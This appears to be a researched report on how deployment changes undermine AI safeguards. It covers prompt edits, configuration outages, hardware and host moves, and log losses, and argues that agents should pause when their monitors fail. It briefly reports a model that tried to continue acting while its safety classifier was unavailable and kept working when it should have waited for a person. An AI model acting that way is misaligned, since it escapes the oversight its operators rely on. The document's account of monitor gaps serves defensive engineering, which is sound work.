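In February, an employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change, so a review seems to have taken place but failed. Users found the instruction because they could read the system prompt, and xAI then removed it. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working, but the users had caught the problem only after release.

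On 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI acknowledged that someone had "circumvented" its review process, but did not say who had done it or how. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

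These measures did not prevent a worse incident in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to code that ran before Grok received a post. The update had brought back old instructions, including ones to match the post's tone and not to fear offending people. It ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, although staff had noticed the bad replies that morning.

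xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Over the 4 July weekend, the company had deliberately told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out, and this may have contributed. But if old code did add the instructions, reviewing and publishing the prompt file would not have been enough, because the file was no longer everything the model received. A company can guard against this by hashing the fixed part of the prompt after the software has assembled it, and refusing to send any version that nobody has approved.

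### Cloudflare's configuration outages

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had careful checks for new software but not for configuration changes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new software went first to employees, then to free users, and then to growing shares of other customers, and was automatically rolled back if something went wrong. A configuration change, however, reached the whole network within seconds.

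On 18 November 2025, a database change brought down much of Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a website visitor is a bot, and every five minutes a database query generated a file of inputs for it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers had changed the database's permissions, which made the query return duplicate rows. The resulting file exceeded a limit of 200 inputs, and the software that read it crashed. Most of the disruption lasted about three hours, and full recovery took until early evening.

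Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, but each new file went everywhere at once. The partial rollout also made diagnosis harder, because the query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old part. The network kept failing and recovering, so staff suspected an attack. A staged rollout has to cover the files and settings a change produces as well as the change itself.

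Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but all their visitors received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots could have turned away real people. A monitor that only counted errors would have missed this. AI systems often fail similarly, giving a fluent but worse answer instead of an error message.

On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out protection against a serious vulnerability in React, a popular web framework. An internal testing tool did not support the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a configuration system that applies changes instantly. This triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of its web traffic. The company had begun work on safer configuration changes after the November outage but had not finished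 it.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses bad changes. If the bot-detection software cannot read a new file, it now keeps using the old one. These changes address the causes of both outages, although Cloudflare writes that configuration goes out gradually only "in most cases".

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that gradual configuration releases slow development too much to make sense for smaller companies and products. This is a fair objection to building something like Snapstone, but a small company can still keep its prompts with its code and put both through the same review and tests. The objection is weak for a developer whose default prompt reaches hundreds of millions of people.

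### Urgent safety fixes

Skipping a staged rollout is most justified when the change fixes harm that is already happening. If a company limits such a fix to 5% of users, the other 95% keep the dangerous version. OpenAI's late-night prompt edit was useful because it took effect well before the company could restore the old model. Attackers also adapt quickly, so Cloudflare refreshed its bot-detection file every few minutes.

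Engineers write urgent fixes under pressure, with less time for testing, and releasing a fix to everyone at once exposes all users to any mistake in it. A prompt edit that stops one kind of harmful answer may also make another kind more likely. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists using emergency workflows to skip steps as a bad practice, along with making follow-on releases too quickly to observe the results.

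An exemption also tends to spread to changes that are merely convenient. In the case of its December outage, Cloudflare was rolling out the urgent protection gradually. The change that broke the network only turned off a testing tool and did not need to reach every server within seconds. Cloudflare has since concluded that near-instant changes to its whole network are "rarely necessary".

A short first stage would often be a good compromise. Cloudflare's automated checks detected each outage within about three minutes of the first errors, so holding each change on a few machines for ten minutes would probably have prevented most of the damage. If a vulnerability has been open for days, another ten minutes adds little risk. Ten minutes is too short to reveal a small decline in quality or a new weakness in a safeguard, so the company should run the tests it skipped as soon as the fix is out.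 It should also set a date on which the fix expires unless it passes those tests.

The fast path should be open only to changes that restrict what the system can do, such as blocking a type of request or disabling a tool. Loosening a classifier that blocks too many harmless questions can wait for the normal process. Even an off switch needs testing in advance. The emergency switch that Cloudflare used in December had worked many times before, but nobody had applied it to that type of rule. In April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff took part in a drill of the company's emergency procedures. An AI developer could hold similar drills by disabling a tool for a small share of traffic and checking that the classifiers and monitors still work.

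## Moves between hardware, hosts and clouds

Running an AI system on different machines can change how it behaves, even if no part of the system has been edited. Developers often move systems because they add data centres, switch to whichever chips are available, and sell access through other companies' clouds. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, the company serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offers it through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own API. A content hash can show that the weights arrived intact, but the new machines may still compute different answers from them, and some of the safeguards may not have been moved with them.

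### Why identical weights give different answers

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The 16-bit format bf16, common in language models, has no number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips often keep running totals at higher precision, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

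Different chips divide up the same sum in different ways. So do different compilers, which translate a model's code into instructions for a chip, and different *kernels*, the low-level programs that carry out each operation. The order of addition also depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, so the same request can get a different answer when the server is busy. Some code also uses approximate operations to save time. Most of these differences are harmless, but like the rounding in compression, they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

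Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured several of these effects separately in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They gave 2,400 questions to two models that choose one option from a fixed list and counted how many choices changed.

| What changed | Model with 9 billion parameters | Model with 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
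| Kernel for one type of layer | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

The kernel can change by accident. One widely used library chose among three kernels based on which packages were installed on the machine, and the version in the experiment did not report which one it used. An engineer could copy the weights and code correctly and still get a different model because the new machine lacked a package.

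Accuracy scores can hide these changes. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the bigger model got only six fewer right than the original. But 436 of its answers had changed from right to wrong, and nearly as many had changed from wrong to right. A blocking classifier also chooses from a fixed list, "allow" or "block". If a move changed 0.5% of its decisions, that would be 5,000 in every million, even if its accuracy stayed the same. Most would probably be borderline cases, since Blagojevich and Sunderland found that changes cluster where the original model is unsure. The models they tested were not safety classifiers, so the 0.5% rate is only a rough guide.

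Default settings can affect scores much more than rounding does. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on the same hardware with different serving software. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference software but 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program. By default, Ollama discouraged the model from repeating itself, which hurts step-by-step arithmetic, and added an extra marker to the start of the prompt. Turning off only the repetition setting raised the score by 11.7 points. For models of about one billion parameters, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) attributes roughly 39% of the variance in scores under default settings to the serving software.

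Pape and colleagues found that the same reasoning model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, differed by 8.9 points depending on the software used to serve it. A company that tests a model's refusals on one set of serving software and then moves the model to another should therefore repeat at least some of the tests there.

### Anthropic's three bugs in August and September 2025

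In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and did not open an investigation until late August. It eventually found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that served the models.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

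About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The misrouting rate peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platforms and Vertex AI on 16 September, but Bedrock did not yet have it.

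The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic put on its TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week, until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. Customers on other companies' clouds did not have this problem.

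The third bug dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely next token. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit numbers because they ran faster that way. As a result, parts of the program ranked different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released new code that fixed the precision mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in an approximate method for quickly finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. The fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched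 on.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that matched the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the problem there. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Removing a workaround safely is easy only if engineers know everything it does. Anthropic had fixed the fault it added this one to address, so removing the workaround was reasonable. A test comparing the new code's token choices with an exact calculation, across the batch sizes used in production, would have had a good chance of exposing the other fault before release.

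### Why diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a stray character may notice the error when the program fails, fix it and still pass the test. The benchmark result then doesn't reflect the slower and more erratic behavior that users see.

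Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not look at the answers people were complaining about. Loosening these limits for every drop in quality would not justify the loss of privacy. Anthropic instead planned to build tools for investigating feedback that preserve users' privacy. A company can also record facts that reveal little about a conversation, such as which server handled it, which software version was running and whether a classifier returned a result.

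The bugs overlapped, which made them harder to diagnose. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with an ordinary load-balancing change.

Overall averages would also have been of little use statistically. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and cuts the success rate on them by 10 points, from 80% to 70%. The overall average falls by 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points, to 79.92%. By the sample-size formula for staged rollouts, a tester comparing averages would need about 3.9 million tasks in each group for an 80% chance of noticing the drop. Even if the fault affected 16% of requests, the tester would need about 10,000 per group.

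If the tester sends tasks directly to the faulty servers, the full 10-point difference is visible, and about 290 tasks there and 290 on healthy servers are enough to detect it. A company testing 20 routes would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. This raises the number to about 550 tasks per route, or 11,000 in all, which is still only about 0.3% of 3.9 million.

A "route" here has to mean the combination of model, chip, cloud, group of servers and type of request, not just the data centre. Testing Anthropic's long-context servers only with long documents might have missed the first bug, which sent short requests to those servers by mistake. To detect a pure routing error, the company doesn't need to measure quality. It can log where each request went and compare that with where the rules should have sent it, and a single mismatch is enough to start an investigation.

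The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a classifier normally flags 1,000 requests a day and stops running on a route with 0.8% of the traffic, the expected count falls to 992. Daily variation is around 30, so nobody would notice the drop. One test message sent down that route would reveal the gap. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. That is the right place for them, as long as Anthropic reports the results by route.

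### One model on many hosts

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so many companies serve the same one and outsiders can compare the results. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) tested 19 services that offered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, and a broader quality score ranged from 73.8 to 78.6. The best and worst of 19 services would differ somewhat by chance, but the six that ran at 8-bit precision or carried labels such as "Turbo" scored on average nine points lower on AIME than the other 13, which suggests that precision explains much of the gap. The gap did not appear on simple general-knowledge tests. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported that the firm Artificial Analysis had also found surprising differences between hosts of this model, using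 32 runs for each.

Hosts can also handle tool calls differently. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the open model Kimi K2 with vLLM, a common serving program. On the official service of Moonshot AI, the model's developer, K2 made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. The engineer called the first attempt on vLLM "broken". Malformed calls matter for oversight as well as quality, because a monitor that reads tool calls may not recognise them.

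Moonshot also received complaints about low scores on other hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, but then found widespread differences between its official service and the others. In April 2026 it released a set of checks for hosts, including a long mathematics test meant to expose compression damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which makes it practical to repeat after every move. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find problems before customers do.

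Some differences between hosts are easier to see than a change in the model's answers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that hosts serving models under the same name in late 2025 differed in how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. Some returned the wrong status code or an empty error message. A monitor that counts failures by status code could work on one host and miss most failures on another.

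Customers may not know which host they are using, because some services send each request to whichever host is cheapest or least busy. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, show that choosing an open model and turning off deliberate randomness does not make results reproducible when requests go through such a service. Someone who needs consistent safeguards should specify the host as well as the model.

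Closed models vary between clouds too. Abraham and Bucknall documented differences in three areas:

- **Filters.** Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.
- **Precision.** Only one of the seven hosts in their audit, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision of each model.
- **Retirement dates.** Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Bedrock kept one of Cohere's models about 11 months longer than Cohere did.

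A customer who moves an application from Azure to OpenAI's API loses Azure's filter without changing the model or the prompt. OpenAI may have other safeguards that do the same job, but the customer has to check whether they do.

### What has to move besides the weights

Users will complain if a model fails to start in its new location, but not if a safeguard is missing. The team making the move therefore needs to list everything that surrounds the model and test each item from the new location.

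| What has to move | What can go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | The new cloud uses different accounts and roles, and its defaults let in more people | Try to use the model from an account that should have no access |
| Classifiers | Requests bypass the classifier, or its threshold no longer suits the new hardware | Send messages it should block, and compare its scores on a fixed set with the old ones |
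| Log destinations | The new servers write logs to a place that no reviewer looks at | Find a test request in the reviewers' usual system |
| Alerts | The rules still refer to the old servers, which have gone quiet | Trigger an alert and confirm that it reaches a person |
| People on call | The staff who answer the alert don't have permission to stop the new system | Ask the person on call to stop a test job |

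Most moves are gradual, so for a time the old and new locations both serve users. The old monitors have to keep running until the old location finishes its last request, and reviewers must be able to trace an agent's work that started in one location and finished in the other. If the two locations keep separate logs, each log may show only part of what the agent did.

### Moving a protected virtual machine

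Cloud companies run many customers' *virtual machines*, software versions of a computer, on the same physical hardware. *Live migration* moves a running virtual machine to other hardware, with only a brief pause, so that the company can repair or update the original hardware. The cloud company's software can normally read everything in a virtual machine's memory. A *confidential* virtual machine uses encryption and checks built into the processor to prevent this, even if an attacker or a dishonest administrator controls that software. An AI company could use one to protect model weights or a monitor's records on rented hardware.

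Moving a confidential virtual machine between hosts is difficult because untrusted software has to do the copying. TDX is Intel's technology for such machines. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Google's Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody outside the protected machine may read or alter its contents during the move, and that only one copy may run at any time. A second running copy would create a serious gap in oversight, since its actions might never reach the monitor that watches the first.

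Before the move, a small protected helper machine at each end checks attestation evidence from both computers against a migration policy. The policy specifies acceptable settings and acceptable security versions of the firmware, the low-level software that enforces the protection. The helpers then exchange encryption keys. The firmware encrypts the contents of the machine being moved before they leave and verifies them on arrival. The original machine stops while the last changes are transferred, and it can no longer run once the new copy takes over.

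The software inside the machine plays no part in the move and cannot detect it. A customer who checked the attestation before the move may therefore be relying on evidence about hardware the machine no longer uses. It is safer to request new evidence regularly and to decide in advance which destinations the policy will allow.

Live migration and other new features added nearly 35,000 lines of code to TDX's firmware, and more code generally means more mistakes. Google and Intel spent five months in 2025 reviewing it. They found five vulnerabilities, the worst of which could have let a malicious host take full control of a protected machine. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. Intel had fixed all five vulnerabilities by the time the companies published their findings in February 2026, and Google found no evidence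 that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

Before this review, Microsoft and Intel had spent four months reviewing the same version of TDX, including live migration, and had found several vulnerabilities. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced further flaws in the firmware, some affecting attestation, and reported that Google had already updated its servers. The review published in February did not cover the helper machines, which were not yet ready for examination. Customers should therefore expect more fixes and should not treat a successful review as permanent approval.

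The remedy is to install the fixed firmware and then raise the minimum version in the policy, so that a protected machine can't move to hardware that still has the flaw. If a company raises the minimum before updating enough machines, its workloads may have nowhere to go, and staff will be tempted to suspend the rule. It should update the destination machines first and move the workloads onto them before updating the old hardware.

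TDX does not guarantee that a protected machine will keep running, because the host can always withhold computing time. A company that runs a monitor inside a protected machine still needs an external check to detect whether the monitor has stopped. The technology is also spreading to ordinary use. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record that live migration became generally available in April 2026 for some confidential machines that use AMD's equivalent of TDX.

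### TSB's readiness checks in 2018

Banks have been carrying out large migrations for longer than AI companies have, and regulators have investigated some of the failures in detail. Over a weekend in April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its roughly 5.2 million customers from a computer platform owned by Lloyds, its former parent, to a new one. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell, had built the new platform and would run it. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, all 550 branches had problems, and some of the problems lasted for months.

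The new platform had two data centres that were meant to serve customers simultaneously, so that key services would continue if one failed. TSB had planned to test them working together, but in the last weeks it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). The bank's IT staff regarded this as a technical matter rather than a risk. They made the decision informally, without recording it or referring it to anyone more senior.

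After the move, configuration errors across the two centres caused customers' online sessions to fail. Finextra's *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem* reports that TSB acknowledged the centres differed in places, even though their specifications were identical. Testing both might not have revealed every error, and the regulator claims only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of them. Testing was also awkward because there was no separate environment for performance tests, according to a review by the law firm Slaughter and May quoted in Tech Monitor. Engineers had to use the real platform, which was already supporting some live services.

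As part of an elaborate approval process, TSB's board considered a 972-page memo with signed statements from each part of the business. But the final test report arrived only the afternoon before the board met, and the accompanying memo left out the fact that the two centres had never run together under test. TSB later argued that the board's information had not suggested that customers would suffer in this way. That may well be true, but the process was flawed if the board could approve the move without knowing about one of its main risks.

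The bank also relied on a letter in which SABIS expressed confidence that the platform was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the letter, and the suppliers' confirmations behind it, were partly statements of intention or expectation. Some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote the letter, and several suppliers had added caveats. TSB did not check whether SABIS had examined the suppliers' confirmations critically. Computer Weekly reports that IBM, which TSB brought in to help after the failure, saw no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria".

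When an AI company moves a model to another host, it can base its approval on test results, such as "The classifiers blocked all 200 test messages at both sites on Thursday, and the logs reached the review team", instead of forecasts like "We expect the classifiers to be ready by Friday". Naming the sites tested also makes it clear if one was missed. The company should decide which results it needs well before the deadline, and anyone who wants to drop a test should have to explain why in writing to the person who approves the move.

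TSB had not rehearsed a large failure with SABIS and its suppliers, even though returning to the Lloyds platform would be largely impossible once the data had moved. Smaller transfers beforehand had already led to outages and slow recoveries, but TSB was reassured that the platform would have matured by the main move. Two regulators together fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620; he had been personally responsible for managing the risks of the outsourcing (*Final Notice*, 2023).

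## Maintenance and failure of the monitors themselves

A test on the day an AI system is moved can show that its logs reach the review team, but the monitoring software keeps changing afterwards. Engineers patch it, move its storage, rewrite its alert rules and replace it with newer versions. This work can stop the logs from reaching reviewers even if the AI system itself stays the same, and its users will probably notice nothing.

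### From an action to a reviewer

When an agent deletes a folder, the software that runs its commands has to record the deletion (capture) and send the record to a central system (transport), which keeps it (storage). Another program checks the record against its rules and raises an alarm (alert), and someone on duty reads the alarm and decides what to do (person). If any of these steps fails, nobody responds to the deletion. If each step works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only about 95% of the time.

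When a monitor fails to record events, the failure is hard to notice because the later steps all appear to work normally. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio did not produce the log entries described in Microsoft's documentation. The researchers noticed only because they were looking for those entries. A routine release can also cause gaps in logs. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024), a configuration change left the final results of some sign-in attempts out of customers' logs for 40 days. Monitoring can also miss unusual set-ups. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the small share of OpenAI's internal coding traffic that escapes monitoring comes mainly from bespoke or local installations.

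Upgrades can also send records to the wrong place or leave old ones behind. Adobe's *Log forwarding endpoint reverts after AEM rollout in AEMaaCS* describes a fault in which a new release of its website-management service resets customers' log forwarding to an old destination. When Trend Micro (2026) redesigned one of its log collectors, it chose not to carry over existing data because the product is meant for immediate alerts, not for keeping history. That choice is reasonable for the product, but an investigator who needs last month's records has to copy them before the upgrade.

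Alert rules can stop working when the records they check change. In *Azure Logging just Changed*, the security company Vectra AI explains that it rewrote its rules for detecting interference with logging before Microsoft retired one of its logging agents, a program that collects records on each machine. A rule that still looked for the old type of event could have failed to raise an alert during real tampering.

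Staff also silence alarms deliberately, since an upgrade may trigger hundreds of meaningless ones. If an engineer mutes them for a two-hour job and forgets to turn them back on, monitoring records keep arriving but no alarm alerts staff to problems. A mute should therefore expire automatically and cover only the machines being worked on. If the job overruns, the alarms may wake someone at night, but this is a minor drawback.

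During a serious outage, engineers may need emergency accounts that bypass the usual approvals. These accounts work when other systems don't, but the logs of their use may depend on the system that has failed. An engineer who asks a coding agent to help with the repair may also give the agent this access while nobody can monitor what it does. Companies should send records of emergency access to a separate system, make the access expire, and keep the credentials away from agents.

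### Two log losses in 2024

Microsoft lost security logs in September 2024 after its engineers tried to fix a limit in the company's log collection service. Their change made the logging agents switch upload addresses in quick succession, sometimes during an upload. This gradually caused a *deadlock*, in which parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. The agents kept collecting records and saving them locally but could no longer send them.

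Restarting an agent cleared the deadlock, and the agent then uploaded whatever it had saved. But its local storage was limited, and once it was full, each new record overwrote the oldest one. Microsoft could not recover the overwritten records, according to its incident review, which is quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*.

The trouble started late on 2 September, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September. Its engineers took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround, which consisted of periodic restarts, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports. Some services had problems until 3 October. The gaps affected eight services:

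- Entra, which manages sign-ins
- Sentinel, which raises security alerts
- Azure Monitor
- Azure Logic Apps
- Azure Healthcare APIs
- Azure Trusted Signing
- Azure Virtual Desktop
- Power Platform

Microsoft had followed its safe deployment practices without detecting the fault. A staged rollout can only catch problems that someone measures, and a gradual deadlock would hardly affect the usual signs of a bad release, such as crashes. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had fixed the problem by rolling back a service change and had informed all affected customers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data without being notified. Both statements could be true if Microsoft's notices went to people who did not read them, but those customers would still have been relying on incomplete logs.

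Cloudflare had a shorter but more concentrated loss on 14 November 2024, when it failed to deliver roughly 55% of the logs it normally sends to customers for about three and a half hours. Cloudflare (2024) reports a usual volume of 4.5 trillion records a day, so if traffic was average, about 360 billion records were lost.

The incident began when Cloudflare added a new type of log. A bug produced a blank configuration file, which indicated to the forwarding program that no customer wanted logs. Staff reversed the change in under five minutes, but an old safeguard had already responded to the missing configuration by forwarding every customer's logs, whether or not they had asked for them. The safeguard was sensible in principle, because sending too many records is usually better than losing some. But Cloudflare had many more customers than when it designed the safeguard, and it had not regularly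 tested whether the rest of the system could handle the load.

The next program in the chain kept a separate buffer for each customer's logs. It suddenly had to manage about 40 times as many buffers as usual and stopped responding. Cloudflare had built protections against this kind of overload but had never configured them. Staff had to reset and restart the system. The company has since promised alerts for these misconfigurations and regular overload tests.

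### Fail open, fail closed and CrowdStrike

A safeguard *fails open* if the system it guards keeps running when the safeguard stops working, and *fails closed* if the system stops. An electric lock on a fire exit should open in a power cut, while one on a cabinet of dangerous drugs should stay shut. Microsoft's logging failed open, because the services kept running while their records were incomplete. Microsoft told customers, in a notice quoted by Business Insider, that the uptime of customer-facing services was unaffected. Customers could keep working, but people could also keep signing in while some of the sign-in records were disappearing.

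Cloudflare used "fail open" in a slightly different sense, to describe a filter that lets all records through when its instructions are missing. The term is ambiguous unless the designer specifies what stays open. Designers of AI systems can be clearer by stating whether the agent may act while its monitor is unavailable.

Operators often keep a service running when its monitor fails because an outage costs money immediately and everyone can see it. Missing logs matter only if something went wrong during the gap, but then they may prevent anyone from finding out. If a payment system stopped whenever its monitor was down, a monitor that was down 1% of the time would add about 88 hours of downtime a year, which few companies would accept. For a hospital or an emergency phone line, stopping the service when the monitor fails (failing closed) could be more dangerous than whatever the monitor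 was meant to catch.

CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 shows how much damage a safeguard can do when its failure stops the system it protects. The security company's Falcon program watches customers' computers for attacks and receives frequent content updates with new patterns to look for. This update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *Microsoft*.

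CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. A definition file specified 21 inputs for a certain kind of pattern, but the code supplied only 20. The company's tests and earlier updates had used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so Falcon never needed to read it. The new update required a specific value there, which made Falcon read past the end of the list of inputs. Because Falcon ran in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer.

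An automatic validator had checked the update against the faulty definition, not against what the code supplied. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but content updates had no staged rollout. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the bad update after 78 minutes, when crashes had already begun. Ten days after the update, about 99% of Windows installations were back online.

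CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and begun testing every input with specific values. It also now releases content updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. These changes may delay protection against a new attack, but the delay can be short.

The CrowdStrike incident is a good reason to keep monitoring software from crashing the machine it runs on, but a weaker one for letting AI agents act unmonitored when a monitor fails. CrowdStrike's customers lost the use of their computers, whereas a well-designed control for an agent only has to withhold permission for its next action.

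### Pausing an agent when its monitor is down

An agent should normally pause if its monitor stops working. Most agents act in separate steps, such as running a command or editing a file, so the software around the model can hold the next step until the monitor works again. Pausing also alerts staff within minutes and gives them a strong reason to repair the monitor, whereas a missing log can go unnoticed for days.

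The software has to enforce the pause because the model might not wait on its own. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in rare cases, the model tried unsuccessfully to continue when a classifier was unavailable. Staff who used the final version commonly complained that it kept working on a task when an obstacle should have made it wait for a person.

Claude Code already works this way in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, it denies an action if the classifier returns no verdict. Users see a different message from the one that follows a real refusal, so they can tell a broken classifier from a dangerous command. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, Claude Code asks the user for approval instead, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions.

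Human approval is only a partial substitute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the company designed auto mode partly because users prefer not to be interrupted. Someone who has clicked "yes" 50 times in a row probably won't read the next prompt carefully. During a long outage, it would be better to pause most work and ask people only about urgent steps.

Some actions can safely continue without the classifier. By default, Claude Code lets users approve narrow commands in advance, such as running a project's tests, and doesn't send these to the classifier. That should let routine work continue during an outage. But an approved command can sometimes be run with a harmful option that the user did not foresee. Users can send every shell command through the classifier instead, but they would have to wait for each verdict, and an outage would stop more of their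 work.

If a monitor failure pauses an agent halfway through moving a database, the database may be left unusable, so engineers should divide such jobs into parts that each end in a safe state, or approve a few clean-up steps beforehand. Pausing also means that anyone who can disable the monitor can halt all the agents. That is a weakness, but if the agents kept running without the monitor, the same person could let them all act unwatched.

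The rule can be less strict for monitors that review actions afterwards. If the reviewing program is down but the records are still safe, an agent can continue with work that people can undo, and the program can catch up later. This depends on having enough storage. An agent that produces 2 gigabytes of records an hour will fill a 100-gigabyte store in 50 hours. If the outage lasts 80 hours and new records overwrite old ones, as they did at Microsoft, the first 30 hours of records are lost, and those may be the ones that would explain what went wrong. The software should therefore pause the agent before the store is full. If recording has failed, the software should pause the agent immediately, because the agent's actions could not be reviewed later.

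### Monitors that fail together

Adding a second monitor could avoid these pauses. If two monitors are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of the time, which is less than an hour a year.

But suppose both monitors read from the same log pipeline, which is also down 1% of the time. Whenever the pipeline fails, neither monitor receives anything, so both are blind at least 1% of the time. If *s* is the share of time that the pipeline is down and *d* is the share for each monitor, and all the failures are independent, the share of time without a working monitor is

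$$s + (1-s)\,d^2$$

With both values at 1%, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.01%.

| Arrangement | Time with no working monitor | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two monitors that share nothing, each down 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two monitors on one shared pipeline | 1.01% | 88.5 |
| Three monitors on one shared pipeline | 1.00% | 87.6 |
| Two monitors, each with its own pipeline | 0.04% | 3.5 |

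A third monitor on the same pipeline saves less than an hour a year, while a second pipeline saves 85 hours. The second pipeline is expensive because the company has to store and protect another copy of its records. It could reduce the cost by sending only records of the most serious actions, such as deletions and permission changes, through both pipelines.

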